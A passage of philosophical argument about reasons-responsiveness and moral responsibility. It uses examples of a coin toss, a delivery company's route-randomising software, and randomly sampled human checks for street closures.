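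The coin alone doesn't respond to reasons. If heads means the vehicle takes Mill Street, the coin is just as likely to land heads when Mill Street is on fire. But the mechanism that leads to the journey normally includes the person's decision to toss the coin and abide by the result. If she would put the coin away on hearing about the fire, her mechanism can react to the fire. If she has sworn to obey the coin and would keep her oath even then, the mechanism cannot, at least after the oath. Her responsibility may then trace back to the oath, just as a drunk driver's may trace back to his decision to drink.

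The delivery company might have good reason to let its software choose at random between two equally quick routes, since this would keep its vehicles from all crowding into one street. Whether the software still reacts to a closure depends on the order of the steps. If it first removes closed streets and then draws from the rest, a closure reduces the chance of taking Mill Street from 0.5 to zero. If it draws first and never checks for closures, half of the vehicles will avoid Mill Street during the fire, but not because of the fire. This record is much better than the random version's, but for the same reason it is no evidence of reactivity.

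Deliberate randomness can also decide whether a person gets the chance to react. Suppose the company cannot afford to have someone watch every journey, so it selects three in every hundred at random. For each of these, an operator compares the route with the latest notices and sends the vehicle round any closure. Nobody checks the other 97. This service avoids three closed streets in a hundred, as many as the random version, but in those three cases an operator has read that the street is closed and turned the vehicle away for that reason. She would have let it through if the street had been open.

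The lottery determines whether the operator looks, but what she does after looking depends on the notice. The service is therefore weakly reactive to closures, though this would be of little help to the fire brigade. The company also cannot excuse the other 97 journeys as bad luck, because it chose how many journeys its operators would check.
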